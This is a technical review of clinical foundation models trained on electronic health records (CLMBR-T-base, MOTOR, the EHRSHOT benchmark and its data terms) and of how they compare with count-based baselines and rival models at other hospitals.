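The sum runs over a vocabulary of 65,536 codes, and the probabilities add up to 1. In Doctor AI, the same softmax forced several diagnoses to share one total. That isn't a problem here, because exactly one event comes next. But codes with the same timestamp have no true order, so part of the network's training goes to predicting an arbitrary sequence.

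Each of the model's 12 layers looks back over 496 events. Information can pass from layer to layer, so the model can use up to 5,952 events in total. The average EHRSHOT record is slightly longer than that. The longest has 199,913 events, and the model can use only a small part of it.

### From a hospital database to a trained model

An OMOP database keeps diagnoses, drugs, procedures and visits in separate tables. The lab's software package FEMR (Framework for Electronic Medical Records) combines them into one chronological sequence of events per patient. The group's code then repairs obvious errors, for example by moving events dated before a patient's birth to after it and removing codes that repeat on the same day. Another program marks the points in each sequence where a model has to make a prediction and records what happened afterwards.

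The next steps depend on the model. For a count-based baseline, the software counts the codes before each marked moment. For CLMBR, it builds the vocabulary, pretrains the network and computes a representation at each moment. The user then trains a linear head on these representations. The EHRSHOT download includes both the counts and the representations, so a researcher who only wants to test a new head can skip the earlier steps.

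FEMR has changed since 2023. According to Shah Lab's *FEMR*, the current version supports only MOTOR, and anyone training a model like CLMBR should use the old version 0.1.16 or a separate package, hf_ehr. Gitpedia's *FEMR* lists 0.2.4, from July 2025, as the latest release. The EHRSHOT instructions still require 0.1.16 and equally old versions of other packages, on Linux only, so anyone repeating the 2023 experiments has to get this old software running first.

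The current version of FEMR takes its input in a newer format, the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), which stores a record as rows of patient, time, code and value. Matthew McDermott of Columbia University leads the MEDS project, and Shah's group helped develop the format. According to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework*, MEDS is meant to let researchers use the same methods at different hospitals without moving patient data. OHDSI (2026), the community behind OMOP, points users to a ready-made converter from OMOP to MEDS and lists CLMBR and MOTOR among the models for the format.

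The lab now offers EHRSHOT in two more versions. One has the same data as the original files in MEDS format, and the other has the full OMOP tables for the same patients. MEDS standardises the layout of a record but not its codes, since the code column can hold anything. If a hospital uses its own numbers for drugs, a model trained at Stanford will not recognise those drugs even after the records are converted to MEDS.

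### How many labelled patients does a hospital need?

Wornow and colleagues tested this with a k-shot evaluation, in which the task model trains on only k positive and k negative examples. They used another k of each to choose the model's settings, so a test with k = 8 uses 32 labelled examples. They tried eleven values of k from 1 to 128, with five repetitions each, and then the full training set. They kept CLMBR-T-base frozen, trained a logistic regression head on top of it, and compared it with a GBM trained on counts of codes and their broader categories. As in the MOTOR experiments, the counts did not include dates.

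CLMBR-T-base had the higher average AUROC in all four groups of tasks up to k = 64, though neither model learned much from a single example of each kind. On hospital operations, laboratory results and chest X-rays, its lead was largest between about 8 and 128 examples, then shrank as labels were added. On new diagnoses, the GBM overtook it above k = 64. A hospital with a few dozen cases of a disease would therefore do better with the pretrained model, while one with several hundred might do as well or better with a model based on code counts.

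Wornow and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. One is that training a network to predict the next code prepares it poorly for predicting what will happen over the coming year. The same concern motivated MOTOR, but it probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because in the MOTOR experiments a network pretrained on next codes beat random survival forests on all six diagnoses, four of which are also EHRSHOT tasks.

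The other possible explanation is that a few codes may strongly predict a diagnosis. Suppose an order for a coeliac antibody test precedes most coeliac diagnoses. A decision tree can split on the column for that test. CLMBR-T-base has to compress 65,536 codes into 768 numbers, which may leave too little information about a single test for a linear head to detect. With only a few cases, the tree cannot identify the right column, which would explain why the GBM does better only when it has more labels.

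Chance may also play a part. For three of the six diagnosis tasks, the test set has few patients with a new diagnosis: 13 for coeliac disease, 19 for lupus and 40 for pancreatic cancer. If a model's true AUROC for coeliac disease were 0.70, the usual approximation gives its measured score a 95% margin of about 0.16 either way. The margin for a difference between two models is smaller, since both are tested on the same patients, but it is still wide. Wornow and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to add patients.

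The shortage comes largely from how the task is defined. The Stanford data for MOTOR contained 3,453 coeliac cases, but EHRSHOT counts only people first diagnosed in the year after a hospital stay. Doctors usually diagnose coeliac disease in patients who have not been in hospital. Only 69 patients across all three sets qualify.

### The terms of use

The group started with a database that Stanford had already de-identified. To protect patients further, it removed all free text and kept only the 100 most representative short answers, such as "Yes" and "No", after checking them by hand. It also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, to a year between 2100 and 2200. This preserves the intervals within a record, but researchers can't use the dates to study how hospitals change over the years. However, the sample rows on Shah Lab's website have dates in 2001 and 2010, so the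 public files may use a different shift.

Researchers who want the data apply through Redivis, a data-sharing platform, sign an agreement and show a certificate from CITI, a training course in research ethics. The licence printed with the paper allows them to use the dataset free of charge for non-commercial research. It forbids them to share copies, try to identify patients or use the data in diagnosis or care. Access to the weights of CLMBR-T-base also requires a research agreement. Anyone who downloads MOTOR from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, has to accept the EHRSHOT licence, provide the same certificate and agree not to run experiments that harm people. The group did not release the version of MOTOR that it trained on Merative's insurance claims.

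Only the benchmark code is open source in the usual sense, under a licence that allows commercial use. The 2.57 million records used to pretrain CLMBR-T-base remain private, and Wornow and colleagues consider releasing them infeasible. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests, but they cannot repeat the pretraining or check its data for errors. The release still makes the group's claims much easier to check than a paper alone would. It does less for the hospitals that supposedly cannot afford a model of their own, because they can study CLMBR-T-base under the research agreement but would need separate permission to use it on their patients.

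### Privacy and bias

A model trained on de-identified data could still leak patient information. If someone enters the codes they know from a patient's history and the model gives a rare diagnosis a far higher probability than those codes justify, it may have memorised that patient's record. Wornow and colleagues concede that they have no solid theoretical guarantee against this, such as differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model's weights.

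The model cannot have memorised all its training records, which contain about 1.8 billion events, or 13 for each parameter. But memorising a single unusual record takes little of the model's capacity, and patients with unusual records are the easiest to identify. The precautions listed in the paper are de-identified training data, a manual check of the text in the model's dictionary and registration of users. They do not include an attempt to extract records from the finished model, which would have given the most direct evidence of whether it had memorised any. Registration discourages misuse and makes it easier to trace, but Stanford cannot observe what people do with a model on their own computers. The case for restricting access is therefore reasonable, even though the restrictions make the release less open.

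Wornow and colleagues also warn that the model may reproduce biases in the care Stanford's patients received. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, those patients' records contain fewer warning signs, and a model may underestimate their risk. The researchers hope that releasing models in full will help others find such faults. The EHRSHOT dataset is too small for much of this work. Its test set includes 95 Black patients and 4 American Indian patients, and if pancreatic cancer is equally common in all groups, about two of the Black patients have it. The weights are more useful, because a hospital with a different mix of patients can run the model on its own records and compare its errors across groups.

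## How have the models fared at other hospitals and against rivals?

*A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first tests of CLMBR-T-base outside Stanford, on patients of the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. The test was only partly independent, because although Guo ran all the experiments in Toronto, Steinberg, Fries and Shah were co-authors.

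### Toronto and Boston

The two groups of patients differ widely. The 37,960 at SickKids had a median age of 7, and the 44,055 in Boston had a median age of 56. There were eight tasks: death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, readmission within 30 days, and five abnormal laboratory results. The baseline was a GBM that the team trained on counts of codes at each hospital, using all available labels. These are the average AUROCs:

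| Hospital | Local GBM | CLMBR-T-base, unchanged | CLMBR-T-base after continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The unchanged model's lead over the GBM was not statistically significant at either hospital, so the two are best treated as tied. At SickKids, about two thirds of the lead came from predicting low sodium, an outcome that only 92 of the 37,960 children had, about 14 of them in the test set. On long stays, the most common outcome, the GBM did clearly better, scoring 0.866 against 0.815. The evidence that CLMBR-T-base is better calibrated is stronger. Its average gap between predicted and observed risk at SickKids was 0.005, compared with 0.015 for the GBM, and the Boston result was similar.

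When Guo and colleagues trained the task models on only 2 to 1,024 labeled examples, the unchanged foundation model's AUROC was on average 13% higher than the GBM's.

### When should a hospital continue the pretraining?

Continued pretraining starts from Stanford's weights and keeps training the network to predict the next code, now on a new hospital's records, until its predictions on held-out records stop improving. The developers then freeze the network again and train linear heads as before.

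After this step, the model significantly outperformed the GBM at both hospitals, though the GBM was still better at predicting long stays at SickKids. With 64 positive and 64 negative training examples per task, the model matched the average score of a GBM trained on all the labels. But a hospital with only 128 labelled patients would probably get worse results, because the team chose each model's settings using the full validation set, which had about 5,700 labelled patients at SickKids.

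With all the data, pretraining a local model from scratch worked about as well as continued pretraining. But continued pretraining reached a similar level with 10% of the SickKids patients or 40% of the Boston patients, hence the paper's figure of 60 to 90% less data. It was also 70% faster at SickKids and 58% faster in Boston.

The best choice therefore depends mainly on how many records a hospital has. A hospital with a few thousand patients, or without graphics processors, is better off using the released model unchanged. At around a hundred thousand patients, continued pretraining looks like the best option. With more than a million, a local model becomes a reasonable alternative, partly because it can use the hospital's own codes. CLMBR-T-base ignores any code outside its vocabulary, and continued pretraining does not add new ones. Its scores at SickKids and in Boston are quite impressive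 given that it processed 51% and 31% fewer events there, respectively, than the local models.

Stanford's model also transferred better than the other two, beating the Boston model on Toronto's patients and the Toronto model on Boston's. Guo and colleagues credit its larger and more varied training data. Patients' ages may explain much of the advantage, since Stanford's records include both adults and children, while the Toronto model was trained only on children's records and the Boston model mostly on adults'.

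### Columbia's benchmark

In *FoMoH* (2025), Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, none of them from Shah's group, ran a larger test at Columbia University. They used the records of about 5.3 million patients and set 14 prediction tasks: death in hospital, readmission, long stays and 11 diagnoses. For each diagnosis they included only patients already at risk, such as people with symptoms that could point to pancreatic cancer. Predicting which of these patients will be diagnosed is harder than picking cases out of the general population, and closer to the problem doctors face. They also kept the true proportion of cases, whereas the MOTOR and EHRSHOT teams had dropped many patients without the disease.

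The team retrained six kinds of model from scratch on Columbia's records, including MOTOR and its main rival, CEHR-GPT, which predicts the next code and the time between visits. Each model had about 120 million parameters, and the team trained logistic regression heads on the frozen networks. Pang had led the development of CEHR-GPT, so the benchmark is independent of Stanford but not of CEHR-GPT's developers.

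CEHR-GPT came first, with an average AUROC of 0.79, and MOTOR second with 0.78. The best simple model for each task averaged 0.76. MOTOR had the top score on six tasks, more than any other model, but it did badly on two cancers. Seven of the 14 tasks show the range:

| Task | GBM on plain counts | Best simple model | CEHR-GPT | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.958 |
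| Long stay | 0.808 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.846 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.742 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.877 |
| Heart attack | 0.775 | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Stroke | 0.850 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.709 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.489 | 0.722 | 0.699 | 0.584 |

MOTOR beat a GBM on plain counts, the kind of baseline used for EHRSHOT, on all 14 tasks, but it beat the best simple model on ten. That model was usually boosted trees with separate features for the last day, week, month and year, plus the highest and lowest test values. These results support the earlier suspicion that weak baselines explain some of the advantage Shah's group reported.

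Pang and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). MOTOR had the best score for deaths (0.015, against 0.018 for the best simple model) and for schizophrenia (0.100 against 0.128). The score is not very informative for rare diseases. Almost every model scored 0.001 for leukaemia, about what a model would get by giving every patient the same average risk. When the heads had only 100 training examples, the simple models were the best calibrated overall.

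MOTOR performed more evenly across groups of patients than the simple models did. Its AUROC differed by 0.08 on average between groups defined by sex, race or use of health care, compared with 0.13 for the simple models. Some gaps were still very large. For pancreatic cancer, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.325, though the database doesn't record race for 62% of patients and the number of cases in each group must be small.

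MOTOR took 1.5 days to train on a server with four Nvidia H100 processors, counting the final pretraining run and the heads. CEHR-GPT took the same time. The simple models took seven days, probably because each task needed its own search for good settings. Once trained, however, MOTOR needs almost three times as much computation as CEHR-GPT to make predictions.

### Why Columbia could not use Stanford's MOTOR

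All these results are for a version of MOTOR that Columbia trained itself. Pang and colleagues also wanted to test the weights that Stanford had released, but they did not know which units Stanford's laboratory values were in. A creatinine result of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre equals about 106 micromoles per litre. A model trained on values in one unit and given values in the other will mistake a healthy kidney for a failing one, or the reverse.

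A list of units and value ranges would probably have solved the problem. Both hospitals use the OMOP data format and the model's weights are public, but that was not enough to make the model usable elsewhere. Anyone who shares such a model also has to document how it turns numbers into codes.

The Columbia team also tested another Stanford model, which Shah's group had released with *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2025). It is a Mamba, a network that carries a running summary forward, somewhat like a GRU, and can process very long records with little computation. Used unchanged, it averaged 0.70, while the same design retrained at Columbia averaged 0.76. It did worse than the retrained one even with only 100 labelled examples, where a shared model should help most.

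The apparent conflict with the Toronto result may come from how the two teams prepared their data. Stanford's vocabulary describes most diagnoses in SNOMED, an international system of clinical terms. Guo and colleagues converted their records to OMOP's standard codes, which use SNOMED for diagnoses. Columbia's conversion to MEDS kept source codes such as ICD-10, and Pang and colleagues report that the Mamba failed to recognise some events. They did not try continued pretraining. Their result is therefore a warning about using a model without matching the codes first, and weaker evidence that the patterns learned at Stanford do not apply in New York.

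### Rivals on EHRSHOT

CLMBR-T-base has an advantage on EHRSHOT because its developers pretrained it on other patients from the same hospital. Competing models trained elsewhere encounter codes that were not in their training data.

One way around this is to turn the codes into words. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, wrote each patient's record out as a text document, with names in place of codes and the latest test results marked low, normal or high. A general language model then converted the document into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression head made the prediction. The better of their two main models, GTE-Qwen2-7B, has about 50 times as many parameters as CLMBR-T-base and had no pretraining on hospital databases. With all the labels, the AUROCs were:

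| Task group | GBM on counts | CLMBR-T-base | GTE-Qwen2-7B | Both representations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital operations | 0.774 | 0.824 | 0.771 | 0.822 |
| Laboratory results | 0.728 | 0.832 | 0.865 | 0.886 |
| New diagnoses | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.656 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.711 |

The language model's lead on laboratory results depends on how the document presents them. When the document lacked the summary of recent measurements, the model's score fell from 0.865 to 0.714. The much smaller CLMBR-T-base clearly outperformed the language model on hospital operations and X-rays.

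The ranking changed on UK Biobank, where Hegselmann and colleagues predicted deaths, hospital stays and 23 diseases for 387,464 people. The language model averaged 0.736, CLMBR-T-base 0.709 and the GBM 0.690. Many British codes had no equivalent in CLMBR-T-base's vocabulary, even after careful mapping, while the language model needed only the codes' names. A language model may now be the easier choice for a hospital whose codes differ a lot from Stanford's, if the hospital can afford the computing.

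Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted each one separately for the past year and for all earlier years. They gave the counts to a GBM or to TabPFN, a network that other researchers had pretrained on millions of artificial tables so that it can label a new table without further training. They also tried a pipeline in which one language model summarises the record and another makes the prediction.

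At each patient's first prediction point, counts did best on five of eight EHRSHOT tasks, the language-model pipeline on three and CLMBR on none. For pancreatic cancer, counts scored 0.917 and CLMBR 0.859. At each patient's last prediction point, CLMBR did best on one of seven tasks, predicting long stays. These counts contained no laboratory tests or procedures, so adding the timing and grouping the codes sensibly seems to have made a large difference.

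The comparison may understate CLMBR's performance, though, because Gao and colleagues used a GBM or TabPFN as its head instead of the usual logistic regression. The choice of head mattered a lot. For transfers to intensive care, CLMBR scored 0.746 with one and 0.825 with the other. The paper also describes CLMBR as a masked model, but CLMBR predicts the next code. That error should not affect the scores if the team ran the released weights.

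BERT-LER, a masked model from the drug company Sanofi, has the largest training set of these rivals. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, pretrained it on about half of a database of 75 million patients. It beat CLMBR on all five laboratory tasks, by 0.134 for low sodium and by about 0.02 for the others. CLMBR scored higher on six of the other nine tasks, mostly by small margins. The test favoured BERT-LER in one respect, because the team fine-tuned the whole network for each task, while CLMBR is normally used with frozen weights.

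Even the laboratory result is less certain than it seems. In Du and colleagues' table, CLMBR averages 0.785 on the five laboratory tasks and BERT-LER averages 0.829, but Hegselmann and colleagues measured 0.832 for CLMBR on tasks with the same names. The changes to the public labels may explain the difference between the two CLMBR scores.

### Can the test sets support a ranking?

The scores for new diagnoses cannot reliably rank the methods, because the rarer diseases have so few test cases. For lupus, Du and colleagues report scores of 0.81 for BERT-LER (95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) and 0.69 for CLMBR (0.55 to 0.80). They call BERT-LER's lead significant, but a few patients could reverse it. In the table above, the three separate methods differ by only 0.012 on new diagnoses, while each has an interval about 0.08 to 0.10 wide.

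The laboratory tasks have far more test examples, between 56,000 and 101,000 each, but these come from at most 2,212 patients, and repeated tests on one person are not independent evidence. An interval such as 0.907 to 0.912 for anaemia is therefore probably too narrow. Large differences, such as CLMBR's lead of 0.05 over the language model on hospital operations, are more trustworthy. These results don't show how the methods would rank at another hospital.

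### Longer histories and measured values

Shah's group has also tried to improve on CLMBR-T-base. Wornow and colleagues pretrained 16 models on 2.5 million patients to see whether longer histories help. They tried Mamba as well as standard transformers, because a standard transformer needs about 16 times as much computing when its input is four times as long. With up to 16,384 codes of history, Mamba averaged 0.807 on 14 EHRSHOT tasks, against 0.777 for CLMBR-T-base, and beat the best earlier result on nine of them.

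The new model differs from CLMBR-T-base in design as well as input length, so only part of this gain can come from the longer history. It is fairer to compare Mamba models with each other. Among the quarter of patients with the most repetitive records, for example, the Brier score improved from 0.0790 with about 1,000 codes to 0.0746 with 16,384. But another network design, Hyena, got much worse beyond about 4,000 codes. Other evidence suggests that recent events carry most of the information. Hegselmann and colleagues' language models did best with only the last month of the record, and the most influential counts in Gao and colleagues' analysis all came from the last year.

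*One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) extends MOTOR's training target with ORA, which learns to predict both when an event will happen and any number attached to it. For the invented patient with heart failure, MOTOR would learn to estimate when her next creatinine test will be, and ORA would also learn to estimate the result. The researchers compared training targets while keeping the network and the coding of the records the same. On two datasets and with two network designs, ORA's representations did better than those from next-code prediction or from time-to-event training without values. They also did better at predicting times and numerical results, which most earlier studies did not test.

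Laboratory data may not always help, however. At Columbia, CEHR-GPT ranked first without them, and a Llama network predicted deaths better without them than with them (0.900 against 0.847). Pang and colleagues suggest that a fixed-length representation has less room for other information when it also encodes tests. Laboratory values have helped most on EHRSHOT's laboratory tasks, where a patient's last sodium result is an obvious clue to the next.

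### Larger models, and use in care

Newer models are trained on records from more patients and more than one health system. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined the records of over 5 million people in Taiwan and the United States and trained models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as CLMBR-T-base. They translated the two countries' coding systems into a common one, partly with a language model. They report that their model beat CLMBR at predicting new diagnoses in EHRSHOT when labels were few, but those tasks have the weakest test sets. When data were limited, adding records from the other country helped more than training repeatedly on the same records. Epic, which sells health-record software, has trained similar models on the records of more than 100 million patients.

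No published report appears to describe a hospital using CLMBR or MOTOR to guide patient care. The studies covered here all used past records, and none measured whether a prediction changed a doctor's decision or a patient's health.
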